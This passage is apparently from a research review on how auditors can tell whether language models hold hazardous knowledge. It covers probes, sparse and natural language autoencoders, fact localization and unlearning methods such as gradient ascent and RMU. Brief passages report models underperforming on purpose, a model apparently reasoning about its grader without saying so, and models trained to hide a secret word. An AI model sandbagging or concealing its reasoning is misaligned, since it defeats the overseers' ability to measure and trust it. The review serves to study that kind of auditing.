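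One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its designation with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. There were two correct candidate answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The model's output probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three of those pairs, while a probe, a simple classifier trained to read the model's activations, did so in all eight.

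Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe scored 40% higher on average than the best method based on outputs. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Ranking the answer first takes less information than producing it unaided, because the probe only has to distinguish the correct answer from the wrong candidates. Even so, an auditor who saw 1,000 wrong answers to one of these questions could easily conclude that the model contained no information about the answer.

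Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that most of the hidden signal is already present in the output probabilities. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. A probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, while comparing the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" did so 89% of the time. Moving the cutoff between the two answers raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage in ranking shrank to less than one percentage point.

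*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) likewise reports that adding activations to output-based methods improves the detection of wrong answers by only 0.2 to 6 points on the same kind of measure. Judging logic and spotting errors are different tasks from recalling an obscure manufacturer, so neither result refutes *Inside-Out*. But both results suggest that an auditor who can see the output probabilities should try them before anything more elaborate.

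A model may also underperform on purpose. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) cites work that recovered correct answers from the internals of models trained to answer incorrectly.

### Whether Wikipedia is a special case

Encoding rates of 95% to 98% may not be typical of facts in general. The tested facts came from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, and developers probably give Wikipedia priority in their training data. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to other material. Even the least-viewed pages they used may be far better covered than a detail that appears in a single technical paper.

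The best models correctly answer only about 22% to 28% of the hardest obscure-fact questions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, and some of those correct answers may be guesses. The questions come without a source passage, so the models could in principle hold many of the facts they miss but fail to recall them.

Some indirect evidence suggests that most of these facts really are missing. In Bojie Li's comparison of models with and without extended reasoning, the benefit was greatest on questions of medium difficulty and vanished on the hardest ones, as we would expect if there were little left to retrieve. Similarly, Yang and colleagues' training improved recall on three sets of questions but not on SimpleQA, where the models had started at only 4% to 5%. However, they offer another explanation, that the models gave too few correct answers for the training to reward.

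The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A large model encodes nearly all facts that appear in its training data more often than the threshold Gu and colleagues described, as most Wikipedia facts do, and far fewer of the facts below it. The model still fails to recall some of the facts above the threshold.

### What a wrong answer is worth

How much a wrong answer tells an auditor depends on which kind of fact it concerns. Let $e$ be the share of facts in some set that a model has encoded, and $r$ the share of those that it recalls. If the model never guesses correctly, then

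$$P(\text{encoded} \mid \text{not recalled}) = \frac{e(1-r)}{e(1-r) + (1-e)}$$

Gemini 3 Pro has encoded 98% of the Wikipedia facts ($e$ = 0.98) and recalls 74% of those ($r$ = 0.74), so when it fails to recall a fact, there is a 93% chance that it has encoded it. A failure is therefore almost no evidence that the fact is absent. Now suppose the facts are obscure, so that the model has encoded only 30% of them, and that it recalls 63% of those, which was Gemini 3 Pro's rate for the least-viewed pages. A failure is then much stronger evidence of absence, but the model would still hold about 14 of every 100 facts it failed to recall.

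The auditor usually knows neither $e$ nor $r$ for a dangerous topic, and can't use the value of $e$ from Wikipedia. But a questionnaire gives a lower bound on what the model knows. If the questions are too hard to guess, a model that answers 40% of them correctly holds at least 40% of the facts, and possibly many more. To use multiple-choice scores as a bound, the auditor must first correct them for guessing.

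Refusals weaken the bound further. Calderon and colleagues grade a model without counting the questions it doesn't answer, which works for questions about Scottish bands. But a model might refuse most questions on dangerous topics, so the auditor would need a version that doesn't refuse.

An auditor can raise the bound by adapting the encoding test to hazardous documents, cutting off each passage just before the critical detail. Calderon and colleagues suggest that their automated method could work on specialist collections, and testing a frontier model on their full benchmark costs about $500. Combining these truncated passages with extended reasoning, reversed questions and repeated attempts would catch many facts that a plain questionnaire misses. The audit would still cover only the facts the auditor thought to include. Deciding how many questions are needed to claim that a model lacks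 the knowledge is a separate statistical problem.

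## Finding knowledge by looking inside the model

Looking inside the model might reveal facts that no questionnaire covers, because an auditor can search the activations for features without deciding in advance what to look for. If the auditor already knows that the model holds a fact, searching for the weights that store it could help remove it.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary

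A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to pull apart the features a layer holds in superposition. It learns a dictionary of directions and uses a few of them at a time to rebuild a model's activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of these networks on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The procedure runs as follows:

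1. Run a large amount of text through the model and record the activations $h$ at one layer. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer.
2. Calculate a strength for every feature in the dictionary, $f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + c_i)$. The ReLU leaves most features at zero, or off, for any given word.
3. Rebuild the activations by adding up the directions of the features that are on: $\hat h = b + \sum_i f_i w_i$.
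4. Adjust $e_i$, $c_i$, $w_i$ and $b$ to reduce the loss given below, and repeat with more text.
5. Label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

With every direction $w_i$ scaled to length 1, the loss is

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes switching on many features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The network can find concepts without anyone specifying them in advance. *Position* (2025), which recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts, explains that a large body of text involves many concepts but a single sentence involves only a few, so a dictionary that represents each sentence with a few entries will often have entries that match concepts.

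The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. They included features for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in computer code and dangerous topics such as bioweapons. Inspecting neurons one by one would have missed most of the features. Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of features with every neuron in the earlier layers, and for 82% of them, the most closely matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

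### London boroughs and rare concepts

Templeton and colleagues tested how complete the dictionaries were by giving the model phrases such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and recording the five most active features on the last token. The model then wrote a description of each feature, and a person judged whether any description referred specifically to the concept.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked and name dozens of streets in many of them. But even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

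Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often it appeared in the training text. Chemical elements with many mentions almost always had one, and elements with few or no mentions did not. The pattern was similar for cities, animals and foods. A concept had an even chance of getting a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. A feature counted as live if it switched on at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, which left 12 million live features and a threshold of roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features for an even chance of getting a feature.

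The computation needed to train a dictionary grows with the number of features multiplied by the amount of training data. Templeton and colleagues expect the data to grow in proportion to the features if each concept has to appear a fixed number of times. Going from 12 million live features to a billion would then take about 7,000 times as much computation.

Models can store facts much rarer than this. Suppose a fact appears 1,000 times in 10 trillion training tokens, the number of exposures at which Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached 2 bits per parameter. That is only once per 10 billion tokens, so a dictionary would need roughly 10 billion live features to have an entry for the fact.

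An auditor might be able to lower the threshold by training the dictionary on specialist text. Templeton and colleagues' results don't show whether this would work, because their dictionaries and the model trained on very similar data, and they couldn't tell which data set's frequencies mattered. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025), which extends an existing dictionary to a new domain, still describes full coverage as a fundamental challenge. It cites evidence that some of the new entries in a larger dictionary refine old ones. Templeton and colleagues saw this too, when one feature for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary became eleven in the largest.

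### Why a missing feature doesn't show missing knowledge

A model can represent a concept by combining features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City. A feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would be enough to identify it, so a dictionary with no feature for the city itself would still capture the information.

The dictionaries are also incomplete. The three dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so their features missed up to 35% of it. They covered only one layer of the model. Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring how reliably a feature switches on when its concept is present, so a feature that stays off is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

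A more basic difficulty is that activations depend on the text the model is processing. A stored fact affects them only when the text relates to it, and the training data for a dictionary built from ordinary web pages may not include the activations that a specialist question would produce. The auditor still needs the right prompts, though they can be much less specific than the questions in a questionnaire.

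Finding a feature for a dangerous topic is also limited evidence of dangerous knowledge, and Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into it. A bioweapons feature shows that the model represents the subject, as any model trained on newspapers would, but not which technical details the weights hold.

### Describing activations in words

Newer tools turn activations into text. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use a pair of models. One describes an activation, and the other has to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description must contain information about the activation.

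Auditors commonly use these natural language autoencoders on models before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that researchers used them during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 and found cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading.

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether the descriptions reveal information that a model can't or won't give when asked. They gave English essays to Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and asked for the writer's native language. In similar tests, they asked for a blogger's age group and a book's period. They tried 32 wordings of each question, and with almost every wording the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much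 better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so the descriptions have less to add for a stronger model.

The method can also expose a word that a model has learned to keep secret. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) covers twelve models that had learned to hint at a particular word without saying it. The word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions in the text, even though the describing models had trained only on the original models' activations. An auditor who read the descriptions at a few dozen positions would probably notice it. But the hidden word was relevant to everything these models wrote, unlike an obscure fact that never comes up in the conversation.

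Bazzani and Mossing say the descriptions often contain significant false claims. Rewarding accuracy during a short final stage of training reduced the errors, but rewarding it throughout made the descriptions vague. A describing model can also add facts of its own to a description. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two older methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. With the better method, Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% of them correctly from the activations, and it did equally well from the original text alone. When the describing model contained facts that the audited model lacked, it tended to use those facts in its answers. An auditor could therefore conclude that the audited model contains a dangerous fact when only the describing model does.

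Omissions are harder to detect than errors. On two of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, the descriptions became less informative during training, although the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the descriptions lose details that contribute little to the reconstruction. A single technical detail could easily be lost this way.

### Tracing a fact to a layer

An auditor searching the weights starts from a fact the model is known to have. The best-known method is causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, gives "Seattle" a probability of 92%. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.1%. The researcher then restores the original activations at one position and one group of layers, leaves the noise everywhere else, and measures how much the probability recovers. A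 large recovery suggests that those activations carry the fact.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing a fact barely helps predict how well an edit will change it. If tracing shows where a fact is, changing the weights there should work best. The paper tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J using ROME, an editing method that alters one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

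ROME worked almost perfectly at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain. But they also tried three other editing methods and several other goals, including erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. They hypothesize that an edit in one layer can override information that builds up across several others. A fact could then be stored in many layers, and the layers where tracing finds it wouldn't necessarily be better to edit than others.

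Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, reached a similar result for unlearning. They worked with question-and-answer pairs about invented authors and treated each MLP neuron's outgoing weights as a unit. They used three published methods, each of which picked the 10% of units most relevant to the facts to be erased. On both models they tried, restricting unlearning to a random 10% of units gave a better balance of forgetting and retention than restricting it to the units picked by any of the three methods.

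The published methods might have picked the wrong units, so Lee and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they knew the right ones. They trained a model on the facts to keep, using all its weights, and then taught it the facts to forget while allowing only a random 10% of the units to change. Unlearning restricted to those units did no better than unlearning restricted to a different 10%. Across four unlearning methods and two models, they found no statistically significant difference in any comparison.

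Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) offer contrary evidence in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They argue that tracing by effects on the output tends to find the layers that put an answer into words, not the ones that look it up. To find the lookup layers for facts about athletes, they trained probes to read each athlete's sport from the activations and noted where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. Edits confined to those layers held up better than edits guided by causal tracing when the researchers asked multiple-choice questions or retrained the model on half of the edited facts. So an edit's location may affect how thorough it is, even if it hardly affects whether the edit seems to work. However, the method only identifies a range of layers, and finding them took manual analysis of facts the researchers already had.

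Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, also report that it helps to act on the right weights. They identified weights that encode hundreds of specific concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these weights, but directly disabling them removed the knowledge.

### Facts placed in known weights

All of these results depend on knowing where a fact is stored, which nobody knows for an ordinary model. Using one tracing method's answer as the correct location and scoring the others against it would show only whether the methods agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location before training.

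The researchers took two partly trained open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and continued training them on text about 1,200 invented people, mixed with ordinary text. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights. They used gradient masking so that text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight. Three groups became the forget set and the other three became the retain set. The models' general ability hardly changed, and they learned many of the people's details, especially the larger model.

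Boglioni and colleagues then applied three existing unlearning methods. AlphaEdit and MemFlex first choose which parts of the network to change, while SimNPO can change any weight. For comparison, the researchers built OracleGrad, which is given the exact weights that held the forget set. It changes only those weights, using a very simple procedure that trains against the facts to forget and for the facts to keep.

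They measure precision as the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget set's share shows more sign of targeted change than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They measured change in several ways and reported the best result for each method. The table shows their results for email addresses. "Still reproduced" is the share of tokens in the supposedly forgotten answers that the model still gets right. The last column is the change in the larger model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

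| Method | Still reproduced, 1B | Precision, 1B | Still reproduced, 7B | Precision, 7B | MMLU, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 0.500 | 37.1% | 0.500 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 0.500 | 1.6% | 0.500 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 0.515 | 9.8% | 0.512 | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 0.915 | 1.6% | 0.911 | −1.5 |

None of the existing methods did noticeably better than chance at finding the right weights, and this held for phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licenses too. MemFlex matched OracleGrad's forgetting on the larger model while changing weights in the wrong places, so a good score on outputs doesn't show that a method found the right weights. OracleGrad was precise because it was given the location, but its results show that a simple procedure with that information can erase the addresses, keep the retain set intact and do little general damage.

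Boglioni and colleagues also tried to recover the forgotten details. They briefly retrained each unlearned model on other invented people, then prompted it 200 times to see how many of the original 100 people's details came out. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, while AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many. But SimNPO resisted as well as OracleGrad for phone numbers and driver's licenses, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers from the larger model.

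The test's design partly explains the low scores for AlphaEdit and MemFlex. Boglioni and colleagues scattered each group's weights at random over nearly the whole network, so choosing the right layer or module couldn't help. Facts may be more concentrated in an ordinary model, as the lookup layers described by Guo, Syed and colleagues suggest. But the methods' precision was no better within the components they chose.

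*LACUNA* also seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, who found no benefit from knowing where the knowledge was stored. One likely reason is that the weights Lee and colleagues targeted also held facts the model was meant to keep, because the first stage of training had used every weight. In *LACUNA*, facts about the people to forget and the people to keep were stored in separate weights. Another likely reason is that Boglioni and colleagues compared OracleGrad with methods that use different procedures, so some of its advantage may come from its procedure. Running the same procedure on an equally large set of wrong weights would show how much of the advantage comes from knowing the location.

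### Ranking layers by "knowledge density"

Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, choose layers for unlearning by what they call knowledge density. Despite the name, this has nothing to do with bits per parameter. For layer $l$ with weights $\theta_l$, it is

$$K_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \|\nabla_{\theta_l} \mathcal{L}\|_1 \,\right]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on an answer in the forget set. In words, it adds up how strongly the loss responds to a small change in each of the layer's weights, and averages this over the forget set. The result has no unit of information, and the same layer gets a different "density" for every topic.

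A high value shows that changing the layer would affect the answers, but not that the layer stores them. Guo, Wen and colleagues encountered this problem when the values rose sharply in the last two layers. They suspected that the rise came from those layers' role in producing output, so they left those layers out.

The method puts the layers with high density scores back into the original model and unlearns them again, so that changes elsewhere can't mask what remains. On a trimmed version of WMDP, its unlearning resisted retraining better than that of five other methods. After retraining on part of the forget set, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 39% on the rest, compared with 52% to 67% for the other methods. This is good evidence that the whole procedure works, but weaker evidence that the density score finds where knowledge is.

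### How much of the difficulty comes from overlap

Under Premise 3, overlap hides facts from search. Overlap is one reason auditors need dictionaries, but it may also limit what a dictionary can recover. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a unique solution requires conditions such as low overlap between the dictionary's directions, and that it is poorly understood whether sparse autoencoders meet them. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that concepts in natural data may overlap strongly, which makes them hard to extract in a single pass.

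Yet common concepts share the same crowded space as rare ones, and Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries nearly always had features for them; the concepts they missed were rare. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports the same problem in image models, describing a failed search for birds with purple underparts and linking such failures to how seldom a concept occurs. Rarity therefore seems to explain more of the missing features than overlap does, at least for single concepts.

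For weights, the larger obstacle is that nobody knows which ones hold the knowledge. The weights that held information about *LACUNA*'s invented people also helped process ordinary English, but once their location was known, OracleGrad could remove that information without much harm to the rest. The experiment provides less evidence about facts that share weights with closely related facts, which Wybitul and colleagues treat as a separate question from location.

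High density also doesn't explain why facts end up spread so widely. When Boglioni and colleagues gave each group only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models failed to learn the details to a usable degree. Yet 1% of the smaller model is around 10 million weights, and the facts about 200 people come to only 200,000 bits, at a generous 1,000 bits each. Those weights could hold the facts many times over, so the training process itself probably needs far more weights than storing the facts does.

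Premise 3 is therefore right that a search inside the model can miss a fact, but overlap is only part of the reason and probably not the main part. Better dictionaries could make rare concepts easier to find, but no tool can recover a record of where training put each fact if nobody kept one. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers who train on sensitive data may do better to confine it to chosen weights from the start.

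## Whether shared structure makes removal more costly

According to premise 4 of the pessimistic argument, removing harmful knowledge always disturbs harmless knowledge too. But the disturbance may be too small to matter. A testable version of the premise has to be quantitative: the more structure two domains share inside a model, the more erasing one damages the other.

### The trade-off between forgetting and keeping

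Most unlearning methods can run at different strengths, for example with more or fewer training steps. A stronger setting makes the model forget more of the forget set, and usually more of the retain set too. Running a method at several strengths and plotting how much the model forgets of one set against how much it forgets of the other gives a trade-off curve.

A single point on this curve can mislead, because a method that barely changes the model looks harmless and one that badly damages it looks thorough. A fair comparison therefore needs models that have forgotten the same amount. $\Delta_F$ is the increase in a model's loss on the forget set, and $\Delta_R$ is the increase on the retain set. If premise 4 is right, $\Delta_R$ at any given $\Delta_F$ will be larger in models where the two domains are more entangled.

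### Six models with different degrees of separation

Wybitul and colleagues tested this prediction directly. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia, then tried to unlearn biology, which made up about 3.7% of the text. They varied the entanglement by changing how much of training used gradient masking to confine biology to a small part of the network. One model had no masking, and the others had it for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of training, or for all of it.

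The researchers then compared the activations that biology articles and other articles produced in each model's final layer. The two sets of activations were more separated in models with more masking, on all three measures. The biggest change came between 40% and 60% masking, which splits the models into a more entangled group and a less entangled one.

They compared the models at a $\Delta_F$ of 0.4, where a model gives a typical word of biology text about two-thirds of the probability it gave before unlearning. The table shows how much smaller the damage was in the most separated models than in the one with no masking. The neighboring subjects are medicine, chemistry and earth science, which the unlearning methods were not set up to protect.

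| Method | How it works | Damage to the retain set | Damage to neighboring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Trains against biology text and for other text | About 4 times smaller | About 4 times smaller |
| Weight divergence regularization | Trains on other text while pushing the weights away from their old values | About 1.3 times smaller | Slightly smaller |
| RMU | Steers activations on biology text toward random directions | About 4 times smaller | No clear difference |

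This is good evidence for the graded form of premise 4, but it is stronger for some methods than others. The error bars for weight divergence regularization overlap, and under RMU the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated models. Each level of masking also had only one trained model.

The choice of method affected damage to the retain set far more than entanglement did. RMU did about a hundred times less damage than weight divergence regularization. High entanglement therefore needn't make unlearning too damaging, though a method that does as little damage as RMU may not really remove the knowledge.

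Wybitul and colleagues caution that they couldn't change entanglement alone, because a different training procedure may also have changed other things about the models. One obvious candidate is where the knowledge is stored, since masking also concentrates biology knowledge in fewer weights. The unlearning methods had no information about which weights those were, but the concentration may still have helped them.

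The study varies entanglement and not bits per parameter, so the results can't show whether denser storage makes removal harder.

### Whether a fuller model is harder to unlearn

No published experiment seems to have varied how full a language model is and then measured what unlearning costs. A few come close.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) did vary how full their models were, but they then taught the models something new instead of erasing anything. They trained one model with 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens per parameter and another on only 20. They then trained both on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on text like their original training data. The emptier model got better at Spanish without getting worse at English, while the fuller one lost some English with every gain in Spanish. Developers train some small models on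 as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter, so nearly full models may be common. But the same tradeoff may not apply to erasing knowledge, since it isn't obvious that erasing takes up room as adding does.

There is a theoretical reason to think that spare room helps with erasing too. Suppose a model has $P$ weights and the developer wants to preserve $n$ of its outputs. The gradient $\nabla f_i(\theta)$ lists how quickly output $i$ responds to each weight. A small change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights leaves all $n$ outputs alone, to a first approximation, if

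$$\nabla f_i(\theta) \cdot \Delta\theta = 0 \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

These are $n$ equations in $P$ unknowns, so at least $P - n$ independent directions remain free for unlearning. If $n$ is as large as $P$, there may be none. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) presents an unlearning method based on this constraint, for models with more parameters than they need to fit their data. The method outperformed existing ones in the paper's experiments.

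Experiments on image classifiers suggest the same. In *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, Alon and Dar (2025) trained networks of many widths on the same pictures, then used five methods to unlearn between 200 and 1,000 of those pictures. Networks wide enough to fit almost every training picture usually achieved a better trade-off than narrow ones. The wide networks could change their predictions close to the forgotten pictures and leave the rest mostly unchanged. But Alon and Dar didn't measure bits per parameter, and their classifiers, which sort small pictures into at most 200 categories, are very different from language models.

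In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) tested unlearning on a nearly full language model. They taught a model with 31 million parameters six facts about each of 120,000 invented subjects, about as much as it could learn with 95% accuracy. They then retrained it to give the same answer for every subject on one of the six facts. Its accuracy on the other facts fell to 70–80%. This surprised them, because the model could have learned to repeat one answer without losing the other facts. They didn't test a less full model for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from the model being full. They estimate that it held only about 0.65 bits per parameter, so a model can be close to its practical limit at well below 2 bits per parameter.

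If these results carry over to unlearning in large language models, density probably does make removal harder. But the cause would be a lack of spare capacity, which is a different mechanism from the one in premise 4. A model with no spare capacity would be hard to edit even if the harmful and harmless topics had nothing in particular in common.

### How the model first learned the facts

The way a model learns a set of facts can also affect how cleanly it forgets them. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, trained existing models on 862 facts about 100 invented people, presenting the same facts in different ways. They then unlearned some of the facts and summarized each trade-off curve in one number:

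$$A = \int_0^1 R \, dF$$

Here $F$ is the fraction of its original score that a model retains on the facts it should forget, and $R$ is the same fraction for the facts it should keep. If the model forgets everything it should and loses nothing else, $A$ is 1. If it loses both kinds of facts at the same rate, $R$ equals $F$ throughout and $A$ is 0.5, which means the method isn't selective.

Each range in the table covers two unlearning methods, each using either one or three wordings of the facts to forget. In the rows about paragraphs, the models received three versions of each paragraph.

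| How the model learned the facts | What it had to forget | $A$, Llama 2 7B | $A$, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence per fact | Scattered facts | 0.62–0.69 | 0.57–0.66 |
| Three wordings of the facts to forget, one of the others | Scattered facts | 0.56–0.65 | 0.52–0.60 |
| Three wordings of the facts to keep, one of the others | Scattered facts | 0.62–0.71 | 0.65–0.70 |
| Three wordings of every fact | Scattered facts | 0.62–0.72 | 0.63–0.67 |
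| A flowing paragraph per person | Scattered facts | 0.49–0.56 | 0.45–0.52 |
| A flowing paragraph per person | Everything about 10 people | 0.55–0.59 | 0.55–0.56 |
| A paragraph per person, with a separate sentence for each fact | Scattered facts | 0.60–0.69 | 0.57–0.61 |

Unlearning was almost useless when the model had been trained on flowing paragraphs that mixed facts to forget with facts to keep. Giving each fact its own sentence within the paragraph restored most of the lost effectiveness. Wu and colleagues suggest that intertwined wording makes a model learn the facts together, so that an unlearning method can't change one without affecting the others, but they didn't examine the models' internals to check. On a second set of facts, about invented authors, gradient ascent on the Llama model still worked fairly well after training on paragraphs.

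Within each column of the table, every model learned the same facts with the same number of weights. Density can't have differed much between them, yet the trade-off ranged from worthless to moderately good. The experiment covers only facts that a model learned in a short final stage of training, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for facts from the main stage. If it does, hazardous technical details could be especially hard to remove, because they often appear within passages of ordinary science.

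### Damage to subjects that look unrelated

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* that an auditor who checks neighboring subjects for damage from unlearning can miss much of it. They studied knowledge about individual entities, such as companies and medical terms, and scored models from 0 to 1 on questions like "What is Nintendo?"

When Li, Zhu and colleagues made models unlearn entities whose internal representations overlapped strongly with those of certain other entities, scores on those other entities fell by an average of 0.33, although the unlearning requests hadn't named them. Random requests of the same size lowered the scores by only 0.05. The averages cover two models, two unlearning methods and three kinds of subject. The researchers matched the requests by size but not by how thoroughly the models forgot the requested entities,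 so more effective forgetting could explain part of the gap.

The overlapping entities were hard to spot from their names or meanings. On scales from 0 to 1, their names had an average similarity of 0.07 and their meanings 0.66, while their representations scored 0.99. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) similarly reports that the words most strongly linked to easy-to-unlearn and hard-to-unlearn facts formed no coherent topic.

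A general benchmark might also miss this kind of damage, because scores on a separate group of unrelated entities fell by only 0.08. After one unlearning run, the model answered the question about Nintendo by repeating a single word, which is easy to notice, but the damaged models more often gave a fluent description of the wrong thing.

Further training restored much of the lost knowledge, but in ten of twelve tests it also restored some of the knowledge that was meant to be removed. The shared structure that spread the damage also made it hard to restore knowledge about one group of entities without bringing back knowledge about the other.

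### When well-connected facts are the first to go

So far, shared structure has made removal more costly. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2025) found that shared structure can also make a fact easier to erase, depending on the method.

They worked with facts about Harry Potter and about US senators from 2000 to 2010. For each subject they drew a map linking people, places and things that appear together in the source text. A prompt scores highly for connectedness if it names many entities that are close to the most central ones:

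$$\text{score} = \sum_n \text{freq}(n) \times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)}$$

where $\text{freq}(n)$ is the number of times the prompt names entity $n$, and $\text{hops}(n)$ is the number of links between $n$ and the nearest central entity.

Before unlearning, four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters recalled well-connected facts more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. Shah and colleagues then applied two unlearning methods. One, WHP, trains a model to give generic continuations in place of specific ones. It weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. The other, gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's behavior on the retain set, reversed the correlation to between −0.14 and −0.25 for every model and both subjects.

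Shah and colleagues argue that WHP overrides the answer but leaves the route to the fact in place, so the model still outputs facts with many routes more often. Gradient ascent pushes against the weights that support each fact in the forget set. If a hundred of those facts share some weights, it pushes against those weights a hundred times, but only once against the weights behind an isolated fact. The links that made a fact easy to recall therefore increase the damage to it. A method that suppressed every fact equally would shrink the correlation toward zero but wouldn't reverse it.

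This doesn't contradict premise 4, which is about structure that harmful knowledge shares with harmless knowledge. Shah and colleagues measured connections within the material to be forgotten, where the developer wants damage to spread.

The evidence for the explanation is weak. A correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in recall, and the score comes from the source text and the wording of the prompt, not from the model's weights. To test for cause and effect, Shah and colleagues rewrote prompts to name more or fewer entities. Raising the score increased recall from 11% to 69% after WHP but reduced it from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent. However, naming more entities also gives the model more hints. Before any rewriting, the well-connected prompts in this test also had higher recall than the poorly connected ones even after gradient ascent (37% versus 13%), which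 is hard to reconcile with the negative correlation.

If the pattern holds, an auditor should choose test questions to suit the unlearning method. The details most likely to remain after gradient ascent are isolated ones that share little with the rest of the forget set, and a test of the best-known facts in a field would tend to miss them.

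## Whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it

A model can stop answering questions about a topic without losing anything it has stored. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes an extreme case, a method that steers a model's activations away from a topic while the model runs and changes none of its weights. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 43% to 26%, close to guessing, while the score on MMLU dropped by less than a point.

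Most unlearning methods change the weights. The changes might destroy the stored knowledge or only block it, and a low test score is consistent with both.

### Gradient ascent and RMU

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make a text more probable. Gradient ascent does the reverse with the forget set. If $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to a text $x$, the method minimizes

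$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x)\right]$$

where $D_f$ is the forget set. This loss has no lower limit, so gradient ascent will wreck the model if it runs for long enough. A common remedy, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how strongly the method protects other knowledge. Another variant, negative preference optimization (NPO), compares the model with its original version, and its updates shrink as the forget set becomes much less probable than it was under the original.

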